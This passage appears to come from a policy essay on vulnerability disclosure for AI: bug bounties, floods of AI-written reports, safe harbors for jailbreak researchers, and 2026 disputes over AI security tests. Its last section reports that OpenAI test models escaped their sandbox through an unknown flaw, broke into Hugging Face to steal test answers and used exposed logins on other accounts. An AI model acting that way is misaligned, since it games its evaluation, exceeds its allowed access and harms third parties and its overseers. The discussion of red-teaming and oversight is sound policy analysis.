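A vendor can also delay publication just by not answering. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that some researchers then publish after giving the vendor notice, while others ask CERT/CC to make contact. If CERT/CC accepts the case, it plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt to contact the vendor. Going through CERT/CC also gives the researcher an independent record that she tried to warn the vendor.

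Some vendors repair a flaw without announcing it. In open-source software this mainly hides the flaw from users, because attackers can see what changed in the code. Project Zero therefore treats a public patch as roughly equivalent to disclosure, even if it isn't labeled as a security fix. An AI company can hide a repair much more easily, since outsiders can't inspect the model on its servers. It could block a jailbreak on Tuesday and tell the finder on Wednesday that it can't reproduce her report. She might lose her bounty, and the public would never learn how long the model had given dangerous answers. Dated transcripts would help her, especially if she had sent a copy to a coordinator on the first day.

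A company may also insist that the behavior isn't a flaw. Project Zero responds by publishing the details with its own assessment, and it says vendors have judged its reports more carefully as a result. The same approach would work well for many disputes about AI. If a company says its hiring model's treatment of foreign names isn't a security problem, it has little ground to demand that the finder keep quiet about it.

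### From invented flaws to too many real ones

In 2025, bounty programs faced a simpler form of bad faith. People used language models to write plausible reports of nonexistent flaws and submitted them in the hope of payment. One of the best-documented cases is curl, a free data-transfer program that Apple and Microsoft include in their operating systems. The project ended its bounty at the end of January 2026. It explained in a notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that payment gave people too strong an incentive to "make up 'problems' in bad faith."

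Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing and storage software, stopped paying bounties too, blaming a "massive increase of low quality reports". It said it hoped to resume once it had a reliable way to filter them. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid researchers more than $1.5 million since 2012, stopped taking submissions at the end of March 2026. HackerOne, which announced the pause, was less concerned about invented flaws. It said AI was expanding the discovery of flaws and had upset the balance between finding and repairing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

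HackerOne's figures support its explanation. Rice reports in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* that the company's platform received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, and that the share of valid reports held steady at about 25%. That is roughly 5,000 more valid reports than in March 2025, and somebody also had to read and reject about 35,000 others. Rice is a founder of HackerOne, which sells help with this problem, but curl's experience supports the same explanation.

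When curl began accepting reports through HackerOne again in March, without a bounty, reports of invented flaws had almost disappeared. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that 15% to 16% of reports now described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood of invented ones. He credits better AI tools for much of the change. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told him they saw the same trend, so the end of curl's bounty can't be the whole explanation.

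The volume kept rising, and by May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*). The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July so they could rest. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, recalls that no emergency arose, although he could not yet know whether attackers had exploited the pause. By early October the project had 22 confirmed flaws waiting for its next release.

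Accurate reports are harder to deal with than invented ones, because a maintainer can't fairly ignore someone who is right. In November, a scanning service that Anthropic runs and curl had chosen to join sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says that the team confirmed five, all minor. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. Yet an Anthropic researcher had used the same scanner to find the most serious of October's flaws, which could in rare conditions have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. A filter strict enough to block the 45 reports might also have blocked the report of that flaw.

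The flood of reports creates arguments for both shorter and longer deadlines. If many people can find the same flaw with the same tools, keeping it secret for long protects users less. But overworked volunteers need more time to make repairs. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public and has handled only serious ones privately. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit flaws. It also lets anyone help with the repairs or dispute the project's judgment. AI companies could divide reports in a similar way, with a public list for a model's biased or false answers and a private channel for weapons instructions.

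### What the filters cost newcomers

Ending payment removes the motive for invented reports, but it also removes the income of independent researchers who find flaws for a living. A ban on AI-written reports is even less promising. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) says that Google stopped accepting AI reports in March 2026. But at curl, all of the hundreds of reports in recent months had involved AI to some extent, so a strict ban would have turned away everyone who admitted using it.

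Requiring proof is more sensible. heise online's *Due to AI* reports that Nextcloud accepts AI-assisted findings only if the sender has checked them by hand and can prove them with screenshots. A program that runs and triggers the flaw is better proof, because screenshots are easy to fake. Writing such a program used to take skill, but Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two." A working proof is now weak evidence of effort or honesty, though it still saves the recipient time. For AI flaws, requiring proof can also exclude careful people. Someone who suspects that a model gives accurate advice on pathogens may prefer to stop before she has the full answer, and someone who suspects discrimination may need hundreds of trials, which cost money, to show a pattern.

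A program could also take a deposit and return it if the report is useful. Unlike a flat fee, a deposit costs a spammer more than an honest researcher, but the honest researcher's cost depends on what counts as useful. About 16% of curl's reports in 2026 described vulnerabilities and another 43% described ordinary bugs. If the project charged $50 and refunded it only for vulnerabilities, the average report would cost its sender $42, and many of the people who lost their deposits would have found real bugs. If the project refunded the deposit for any genuine bug, the average cost would fall to about $21, while someone who sent 100 invented reports would lose $5,000. Even a refundable $50 could deter a student, or a researcher in a country where that is a week's pay.

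Bounty platforms also score researchers on their past reports, and some programs accept only people with good scores. Scores help keep out throwaway accounts, but beginners have none, and someone with a good AI tool can build one from trivial bugs. Scores are also a poor measure of who can test an AI model. A biologist who notices that a chatbot has corrected a dangerous mistake in a virus protocol may never have reported a software bug, so a program that ranked reports by score would put hers last. The program could instead let new reporters send one or two reports a month without a score. That is enough for the biologist and far too few for a spammer, provided that he can't open more accounts.

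## AI companies' promises not to punish researchers

A bounty rewards a researcher for reporting a flaw, but it doesn't necessarily stop the company from suing her or closing her account over the testing that uncovered it. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors asked AI companies to promise to do neither, in a paper called *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. At least one company changed its terms in response. Developers now pay for more kinds of safety findings, but the public programs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still exclude most jailbreaks. Anthropic also still reserves the sole right to decide who acted in good faith.

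### Lawsuits and account bans

The proposal separates a legal safe harbor from a technical one. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its rules for good-faith research. It would treat their testing as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim against them for breaking digital locks, and waive any terms of service that forbade the work. If someone else sued them, the company would make it known that they had acted in good faith. The promise could not bind prosecutors, so researchers would still need to avoid producing anything illegal to generate.

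Under the technical safe harbor, an AI company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, let suspended researchers appeal, and restore the accounts of those it had wrongly punished. It would also promise not to restrict research merely because the findings might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would avoid disrupting the service, and if they came across someone else's data they would stop, report it and delete their copies. Anyone could qualify, with or without an employer. The protection would cover tests for any behavior that the company's usage policy prohibits, such as hate speech or dangerous advice, as well as tests for security flaws.

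Longpre and his co-authors argue that these promises would not help malicious users, who would lose the protection once an investigation showed what they had done. Their argument is convincing for the promise not to sue, because AI companies rarely sued people for breaking their terms anyway, and a criminal could still go to prison.

The argument is weaker for promises not to ban accounts. If a criminal keeps his account for another week, a later finding of bad faith doesn't undo what he did with the model in that time. A company can therefore offer the legal promise to everyone but has good reason to attach conditions to the technical one. Honest testers, however, are more likely to face a ban than legal action.

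### What seven developers offered in 2024

The proposal included a review of the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Some of these companies already had safe harbors, but mainly for conventional security research, such as looking for ways into other people's accounts. Their terms prohibited much of what AI testers do, including jailbreaking. Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

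Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when enforcing their usage policies, and the review found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. A researcher who lost her account at another company might never learn which prompt was the reason or whom to ask.

After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety. Longpre and his co-authors welcomed the change but thought it was still unclear which activities the new wording covered.

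### How strong is the evidence of bans?

The best-documented case involves Reid Southen, an artist who tested the image generator Midjourney and found what he and Gary Marcus called a "visual plagiarism problem." Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions cost him hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to make new accounts harder to open. The company also added a warning to its terms for users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

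Southen co-wrote the proposal, so he has an interest in its argument, but he also gave a specific account under his own name that Midjourney could dispute. The co-authors also knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection during public-interest research. Those cases are harder to assess because the co-authors withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They also wrote that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

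This is good evidence that companies suspended honest researchers, but it doesn't show how many they suspended or whether they knew these users were researchers. An automated filter that closes the account of anyone who asks about explosives will catch researchers even if nobody at the company wants to silence them. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief based on the proposal, claims that companies "often" block safety research through their terms or by suspending people who report flaws, which is more than this evidence supports.

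The evidence that fear of bans deters research is weaker still. It comes from informal discussions among the co-authors and their colleagues, who did not count how many studies researchers had abandoned. Some of them had waited for others to go first, chosen less offensive topics, or shared findings only with close contacts. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test. The proposal acknowledges that its sample leaves out people who avoided safety research altogether, which could make the problem look smaller than it is. But people who campaign for a protection may be more likely to remember cases that support it.

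The proposal cites a more concrete example from social media. In a 2023 Ars Technica report, more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk, its owner, would sue them. It is reasonable to expect similar fears among AI testers, especially since they can't study a closed model at all without an account. But these accounts of bans and fear date from 2024 or earlier, and the companies have since changed their programs. The evidence justifies an appeals process, which costs little, but doesn't establish that bans have prevented much research.

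### HackerOne's AI Research Safe Harbor

In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard promise that its customers could adopt. It had earlier urged the Justice Department to explain how the department's charging policy applied to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, praised the charging policy in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* but warned that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research."

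HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* fills much of this gap by covering tests for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome." A researcher who shows that a hiring model marks down applicants with foreign names would qualify, whether or not the bias counts as a security flaw. The definition also omits the Justice Department's troublesome word "solely." The researcher must still design her work to avoid harm and use the results primarily to make the system or its users safer.

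A company that adopts the statement promises not to sue or report a good-faith researcher, even if she bypassed its technical protections. It also exempts her research, "on a limited basis," from any of its terms that would interfere with the work. If someone else takes legal action against her, the company will confirm on request that she acted in good faith. The company doesn't have to protect a researcher who takes sensitive data, copies the system to build a competing product, or refuses to hand over her findings until the company pays.

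The promise covers only research reported to the company while its program is active, so it doesn't protect someone who publishes a jailbreak without reporting it. It also covers only systems that the company owns or controls. This is a serious limit because most businesses build their chatbots on someone else's model. A bank could invite researchers to attack its customer service chatbot, but it couldn't stop the developer of the underlying model from objecting to the same prompts.

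In its guidance to customers, HackerOne sets out three principles for a good safe harbor:

- It should apply by default to all good-faith research, including work that the researcher did before she read or accepted any terms.
- The company should not decide by itself whether she acted in good faith. The two sides should try to agree, and if they can't, they should look to best practices and standards.
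- The company should not withdraw protection afterward because of a later disagreement.

The first principle helps people who find a flaw by accident and only then look for somewhere to report it. The second does not specify an arbitrator, and "best practices" are a poor substitute when testers and developers still disagree about what responsible jailbreaking looks like. The third has an exception for clear evidence of bad faith, in which case HackerOne considers that the protection never applied. That is logical, but somebody still has to decide whether the evidence is clear. Because these principles appear in the guidance and not in the statement that companies adopt, a researcher might struggle to enforce them.

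The statement doesn't mention account bans. Its exemption from the terms of service removes the most obvious reason for closing a researcher's account, and the researcher could argue that banning her for exempted conduct would break the promise. A company that wanted to be clear would still have to add that it will keep her account open.

It is also unclear whether any major AI developer has adopted the statement. HackerOne's announcement (2026) listed Anthropic among the company's customers but named no one that had made the new promise. HackerOne's older safe harbor, for conventional security research, is on by default for new programs, but customers must opt in to the AI version. Even so, pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a count by the maker of an automated hacking tool, found the older one in only 171 of the 590 programs visible to one researcher's account (29%),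 about four years after HackerOne introduced it. The audit did not count the AI version, which was then less than four months old.

### Anthropic's policy of May 2026

Anthropic published the current version of its bug bounty policy on May 7, 2026. The company "will generally presume" that a researcher is acting in good faith if she follows the policy and agrees to test only to find and report vulnerabilities, go no further than necessary to prove one, stay out of other people's accounts, and make no threats or demands for payment. The Justice Department's policy offers her no such presumption. But Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" to judge her good faith, and repeats in the safe harbor that she qualifies only "in our sole determination."

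That wording conflicts with HackerOne's second principle. The policy also falls short of the first, because the presumption depends on conditions that someone who finds a flaw by accident may not have met. For example, testers must create their accounts with a HackerOne email address and label their requests with their HackerOne username.

The policy gives researchers more protection against withdrawal, because Anthropic promises to keep applying the rules that were in force when a researcher disclosed a flaw. It can't tighten the policy in June to punish a report from May. But it could still change its mind about whether the researcher acted in good faith under the old rules.

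Some of the conditions are stricter than they first appear. Researchers must not "retain any data" they collect. This is sensible for customers' records, but read literally it would also require a researcher to delete the transcripts that prove what she found. She must obey all applicable laws, so she could lose the protection over an unrelated legal dispute, as researchers once could under the copyright exemption. She also must not live in a country under American sanctions. Anthropic may have little choice about whom it can pay, but that doesn't explain why it should withhold a promise not to sue from a careful researcher there.

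She must also keep the flaw secret until Anthropic confirms in writing that she may disclose it. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, and it promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. But the policy sets no deadline for the confirmation, so Anthropic could delay publication indefinitely by not replying. OpenAI's 2023 bounty rules also required researchers to get permission before disclosing a flaw, but according to SiliconANGLE (2023), OpenAI aimed to give it within 90 days.

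The most important clause for AI safety testers excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from the program. Anthropic asks people to email it about such problems, but its safe harbor covers only research done "in accordance with this Policy," so it probably doesn't protect a person who jailbreaks Claude and sends in the transcript. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), a separate document on its website, likewise excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" while welcoming reports of jailbreaks. The company therefore invites these reports without promising to tolerate the testing that produces them. The safe harbor also concerns only legal action, so even a researcher who qualifies has no assurance of keeping her account.

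A safe harbor badge on a program's page doesn't settle what a company has promised, because the program's own text may conflict with it. Until May 2026, Anthropic ran a second program on HackerOne, for vulnerability reports. HackerOne's records marked it as covered by the older safe harbor, whose guidance opposes unilateral decisions, but the program's text still included the words "sole discretion." When Anthropic closed that program and sent researchers to the bug bounty, the record for the bounty showed neither of HackerOne's safe harbors.

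### Where companies pay for jailbreaks

OpenAI has gone further than its competitors by opening a public program for reporting safety problems. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) began accepting reports about AI agents that take harmful actions, leaks of its proprietary information, and ways to get around account controls, including bans. The program also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that another person's AI agent obeys them. To qualify, such an attack must work at least half the time. This threshold spares OpenAI from investigating attacks that rarely work, but it also excludes some serious flaws. An attack that succeeds one time in five would still hijack 2,000 of 10,000 agents that read the same page.

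OpenAI's safety bug bounty program excludes most jailbreaks, such as those that make a model respond rudely or give information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy. The top reward is $7,500, and OpenAI has discretion over all payments, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. According to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, OpenAI paid for two reports in the first few days, at an average of $500 each. The maximum for a conventional security flaw was $100,000.

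The larger rewards for jailbreaks come from private programs. In July OpenAI (2026) made its bounty for biological risks permanent and doubled the top prize to $50,000. To win, a tester must find a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the model's safeguards across a whole set of dangerous questions. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

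In the program's earlier version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), testers had to find one prompt that made the model answer five biology questions from a fresh conversation without triggering moderation. The terms made all prompts, answers, findings and communications confidential. Keeping the prompts and answers secret is justified when they might help someone make a weapon, but secrecy about the findings and communications is harder to justify because it prevents a tester from telling the public that the safeguards failed or that OpenAI ignored her.

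Anthropic has also paid for jailbreaks in programs separate from its main bounty. It first offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, by invitation only. It later raised the maximum to $25,000 for attacks on unreleased safeguards, as announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Anthropic now lists bounties for flaws in its classifiers among its reporting channels.

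Google started a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025, with rewards of up to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and "alignment issues," meaning when a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google still wants people to report these problems but doesn't think a bounty is the right way to handle them.

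| Program | What it pays for | Treatment of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's main bug bounty | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Outside the program, but Anthropic accepts reports by email |
| OpenAI's public safety bounty | Harmful actions by agents, prompt injection, leaks, and weak account controls | Mostly excluded, with exceptions case by case |
| OpenAI's private biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | The purpose of the program, for approved testers who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
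| Google's AI bounty | Security flaws and some kinds of abuse | Excluded, but Google encourages reports |

Companies have a fair reason for not paying for every jailbreak. OpenAI left model behavior out of its first bounty in 2023, explaining that such problems often need "substantial research and a broader approach," SiliconANGLE reported. A program that pays per bug works badly when thousands of differently worded prompts exploit the same weakness. But a company can decline to pay for jailbreaks and still promise not to punish the people who report them. Companies that use one set of rules for both leave people who study model behavior unprotected for a reason that concerns only payment.

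These promises might not protect a graduate student who discovers that a chatbot refuses to help forge prescriptions in English but will help in Zulu. Suppose she runs 400 prompts over a weekend to measure how often this happens, and on Sunday an automated filter closes her account. OpenAI's biology bounty doesn't cover forgery. Its public program might make an exception, but only if the flaw has a specific remedy, and a model's weakness in a whole language may not have one. Anthropic and Google would accept her report but don't clearly protect the tests behind it. These companies are unlikely to sue her, but she needs her account to finish measuring the problem and later check whether the company has fixed it.

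### Why companies want the last word

Anthropic doesn't explain in its policy why it keeps sole discretion, but there is a reasonable case for it. If the rule were precise, an abuser would know exactly what he had to do to be protected. For example, if a company promised never to ban anyone who reported a jailbreak within 72 hours, a criminal could use each one for 71 hours and then report it. He could also find five jailbreaks, report the weakest, and point to that report if the company questioned him about the others.

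The company may also have evidence it can't safely reveal. If Anthropic had explained in detail why it banned the accounts in its biology cases, the next group would have learned what to hide.

A company that judges its own critics has an interest in the outcome. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, accuse AI companies of implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose safety flaws. Such a threat can work even if the companies never act on it. A tester who depends on one account for her research has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company that controls it, even if its staff would never consider punishing her. A company can also cite a respectable reason for a ban that also suits its interests, as Facebook cited privacy when it shut out the New York University researchers.

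The argument about abusers justifies a flexible standard, but it doesn't follow that the company alone should apply it. Courts and regulators routinely apply flexible standards. An outside reviewer could decide that a man who used a jailbreak for 71 hours before reporting it had not acted in good faith, even if no rule set a time limit. The reviewer could also examine the company's secret evidence in confidence.

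The words "sole discretion" may give a company less freedom than they appear to. American contract law usually requires a party to exercise its discretion in good faith, so a company that punished a tester it knew to be honest might breach its own agreement. But courts differ on how much such wording allows, and few testers could afford a lawsuit.

### Review before or after a ban

Longpre and his co-authors propose two ways to take some of these decisions away from companies. One is to let universities, nonprofits or public bodies approve researchers before they start. The developer would give each organization its own access keys, and the organization would decide who could use them and would be responsible for any misuse. There is a precedent in social media, where the University of Michigan acted as the intermediary for research on Meta's user data.

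Advance approval tells a researcher whether she is protected before she starts, and it helps the company distinguish her prompts from an attacker's. But organizations that are held responsible for misuse will be tempted to approve only projects that look low-risk, and the tests that most need protection often look the most alarming. Approval can also be slow, as Goanta and Iamnitchi found in Ireland, and people without an institution would need to find a sponsor. Southen, the artist whose suspensions the proposal describes, might not have found a sponsor before he had results to show.

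An impostor would have to fool the organization instead of the company. A spy with a university post could do that, as Kogan's history at Cambridge suggests. According to the proposal itself, the system would also have severe limits if companies chose only a few partners or left out their critics.

The other option is to let the company ban a tester first and have someone independent review the ban. The company would answer appeals within a fixed time, give its reasons, and publish its criteria and the results. A reviewer at this stage can see what the tester did, so he has less need to ask who employs her. He could compare her prompts with her notes and check whether she reported the flaw before the company confronted her.

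Delay is the main drawback, and how much it matters depends on the test. If a researcher has been measuring racial bias, the company could restore her account during the review, because another week of her questions will hurt nobody. If she has been asking for help with a virus, it is safer to keep the account closed until the reviewer decides. The student with the Zulu prompts falls between these cases, so the company could let her continue under a daily limit.

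Anthropic's bounty hunters already attach a label to their requests, a practice that would make such reviews easier. Adding the label takes an honest tester almost no effort, but an abuser would avoid it because it would help the company watch him. If companies let people register accounts for jailbreak research in the same way, a reviewer could count advance registration in a tester's favor. Registration should not be compulsory, because many people discover jailbreaks by accident, and an abuser could register one account and use another for the abuse. Companies should also remain free to suspend registered accounts.

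Appeals would also produce evidence that the debate about bans lacks. If a company published how many suspended users claimed to be researchers, and how many of those an outside reviewer reinstated, outsiders could tell whether wrongful bans are rare accidents or a regular part of testing AI. The reasons the company published for its decisions would have to be fairly general, because abusers can appeal too, and they may care less about getting their accounts back than about learning how the company caught them.

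## Three controversial AI security tests of 2026

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to get help with security work from a new Anthropic model, and the U.S. government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were evaluating had broken into real organizations. In October, a startup called Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's business systems, and Anthropic accused the startup of breaking its bug bounty rules. There is no evidence that any of the testers meant harm, but they differed greatly in how careful and open they were, and in how much damage followed.

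### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's short-lived cost-cutting body, founded Cathedral a few months before the test. Investors have given it $160 million and value it at $1.4 billion, as Yildirim reports in *Former DOGE Staffers’ New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (2026). Most public information about the test comes from an October 26 *Washington Post* article by reporters who had seen a draft of Cathedral's report.

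The startup Cathedral ran its AI agents under Anthropic's bug bounty program. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. The agents then turned to third-party business software that Anthropic uses, and in less than 12 hours they found ways to reach sensitive information. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of this activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day.

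凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the *Post* article, describes the rest of the sequence. Cathedral says it reported its findings through the program earlier in October and also told the vendors of the flawed software. Anthropic informed federal officials, disabled the affected software, and restored it once the vendors confirmed a fix.

Both companies agree that the agents got into Anthropic's systems through other companies' products. Anthropic confirmed that the agents accessed a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic records of user accounts. It said they had not reached source code, model weights or users' conversations, and Cathedral's list of what it found includes none of these.

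That list is still more alarming than Anthropic's. It includes meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models. Both lists could be accurate, because press accounts differ on whether the agents opened such records or only found a way to reach them, which would be much less intrusive.

The companies also disagree about how much the findings matter. Cathedral's draft says that weaknesses in ordinary software "should be a wake-up call for every company in America," while Anthropic says the startup exaggerated the implications for national security. The *Post* asked Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, to review the report. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better. His opinion is good evidence that the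 work was useful, but it doesn't show that Cathedral followed the rules.

### Did Cathedral follow the rules?

The policy that Anthropic published in May 2026 is the best available standard, although the company may have changed it before October. The program covers vulnerabilities in Anthropic's "infrastructure and code," and rented software isn't clearly either. But the policy does provide for such findings by offering $100, at Anthropic's discretion, for a flaw that another company repairs with Anthropic's coordination. So Cathedral can argue that it was entitled to examine how Anthropic had connected this software to its own systems.

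Its position is weaker if the agents entered a vendor's servers, because Anthropic can't authorize access to computers it doesn't own. The vendor could sue even if Anthropic welcomed the report. Nobody has named the vendors, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them ran bounty programs that allowed the test.

The policy also tells researchers to exploit a flaw no further than is "minimally required" to prove it, and to avoid the content of any communications unless they come across it by accident. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic's Business Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports Cathedral's claim that it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice. That claim is reasonable if its agents opened one Slack message, saw what it was and stopped. It would be much harder to defend if they searched the messages for discussions of unreleased models. The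 variety of material on Cathedral's list does not settle the question, because several flaws might each have needed their own proof.

Anthropic mainly accuses Cathedral of not disclosing everything it had done. The policy requires researchers to give enough detail for Anthropic to reproduce a flaw and to report any data they access by accident, but it does not expressly ask for a record of every step. If Cathedral left out several days of failed attempts, it made Anthropic's investigation harder but arguably broke no written rule. Failing to report records that its agents had opened would break one of the policy's most important rules. Anthropic has not said publicly which of these it means.

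The condition on publication is the one Cathedral seems most likely to have broken. Cathedral needed Anthropic's written confirmation before telling anyone else about the flaws, but reporters saw its draft, and a senior official told the *Post* that the report had circulated inside the government. Anthropic may have given permission, and its reported complaints don't mention publication. Cathedral's decision to tell the vendors is easier to defend, because the policy lets researchers report similar flaws to other organizations.

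Finally, the policy presumes good faith only if the tester's "sole purpose" is to find flaws and report them to Anthropic. People familiar with Cathedral's plans said it wanted to draw attention to security problems at leading AI developers. Cathedral also sells AI security tools to companies and the government, so a widely reported break-in at Anthropic is good advertising. A $100 reward is unlikely to have been its motive. But "sole" can't sensibly exclude testers who also hope to win customers, and neither can "solely" in the Justice Department's charging policy.

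Cathedral's government ties also make its motives harder to judge. Three federal agencies have recently hired it, according to the official who spoke to the *Post*. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, used to be the Pentagon's chief data officer and reportedly took part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use the company's models. This gives Anthropic's supporters a reason to suspect a grudge, but nothing public shows that the dispute led to the test. Anthropic has its own interest in making the intrusion look small and the intruder look careless.

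Anthropic's monitoring detected Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, so the report was not the useful sign of honesty that an earlier one would have been. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Anthropic's spokesperson on this point, but it is unclear from the statement whether Cathedral knew it had been detected when it filed its report.

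Much of the dispute depends on facts that the two companies could document. Cathedral should have logs of the commands its agents ran, and Anthropic and the vendors should have records of what the agents opened. An independent reviewer could compare them in a few days without publishing any flaws. But under Anthropic's policy, the company that was broken into decides whether the intruder acted in good faith.

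### The Amazon finding and the export controls

Anthropic could check Cathedral's report before acting on it, but in June it lost control of the response to a different finding. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and does business with it, found a way to get help with security work from Anthropic's new model, and the finding reached the U.S. government. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned to the market on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the government's new powers over model releases as licensing in practice, although the president's order disclaims any licensing requirement.

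A company that receives a report of a jailbreak can block the prompt, retrain the model or decide that the problem is minor. A government that can remove the whole product would also affect people who had nothing to do with the test if it used that power. A hospital's security team, for example, might lose the model it was using to check its own network. A tester who sends a finding to such a government should therefore take more care than usual to describe how serious it is.

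A comparison is the most useful thing a tester can include in her report. If she finds that a new model will explain a software weakness when she rephrases her request, she should put the same request to older models and look for the answer in public sources. If the older models give the same help, withdrawing the new one protects almost nobody. The case for urgent action is much stronger if only the new model can turn the weakness into a working attack. She should also report how often the method worked and how much skill it took, because an official who sees only the one successful transcript can easily overestimate the danger.

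Security help also has honest uses, because people have to find a weakness before they can repair or exploit it. If a report records only that the model gave forbidden help, readers can't tell whether that help would do more for attackers than for defenders.

Good faith would normally require her to tell the developer, Anthropic, as well, ideally first. Anthropic could then say whether it already knew of the method, whether a filter elsewhere would have stopped an attack, and how long a fix would take. Going to the government first is justified if the danger is immediate or the developer has ignored earlier warnings. Even then, there is usually little reason not to tell the developer too, since it can act fastest.

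She should disclose her employer's interests, which in Amazon's case conflict. As an investor and partner, Amazon could expect to lose money if Anthropic's products left the market, which makes malice less likely. But Amazon also develops its own models, and a company in its position could gain from a rival's trouble. An official can't establish the motive by guessing, and doesn't need to if the test can be repeated.

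Whistleblower laws can largely ignore motive because an investigator checks the claim before anyone is penalized. This safeguard disappears if officials act first. A competitor could then seriously harm a rival by reporting a real but trivial jailbreak. The best protection is for the authority to reproduce the finding, hear from the developer and consider a narrower remedy, such as restricting one capability, before acting. In an emergency, the authority might still need to act within hours, but it could review the decision a few days later.

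An excessive response can also discourage the next report. A researcher may say nothing if she knows her finding might take a product away from thousands of customers, especially if her employer has money at stake. Developers also have a reason to give partners less access or make them promise secrecy. Requiring a product to stay off the market until nobody can jailbreak it would be even worse, because no developer could meet that condition.

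### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

The first of the July incidents became public on July 16, when Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. Willison (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Hugging Face thought the agent came from a security research setup but did not know which model was running it. On July 21, OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own.

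OpenAI (2026) tested how well several models could attack software. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never planned to release. To find out the most they could do, OpenAI made them less likely to refuse requests for attacks and left off the filters that protect its public products. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in a program there and used it to get out.

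They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI says all the evidence suggests that they were pursuing this narrow goal. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by the time the two companies made contact. OpenAI says its own security staff had also noticed the unusual activity.

On July 28, OpenAI added that the models had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. The models used two of the accounts to support the attack and only read the contents of the other two. Models had also entered a few accounts during other evaluations. OpenAI said it would notify the services' owners, and it told the company that made the software about the flaw that had let the models escape.

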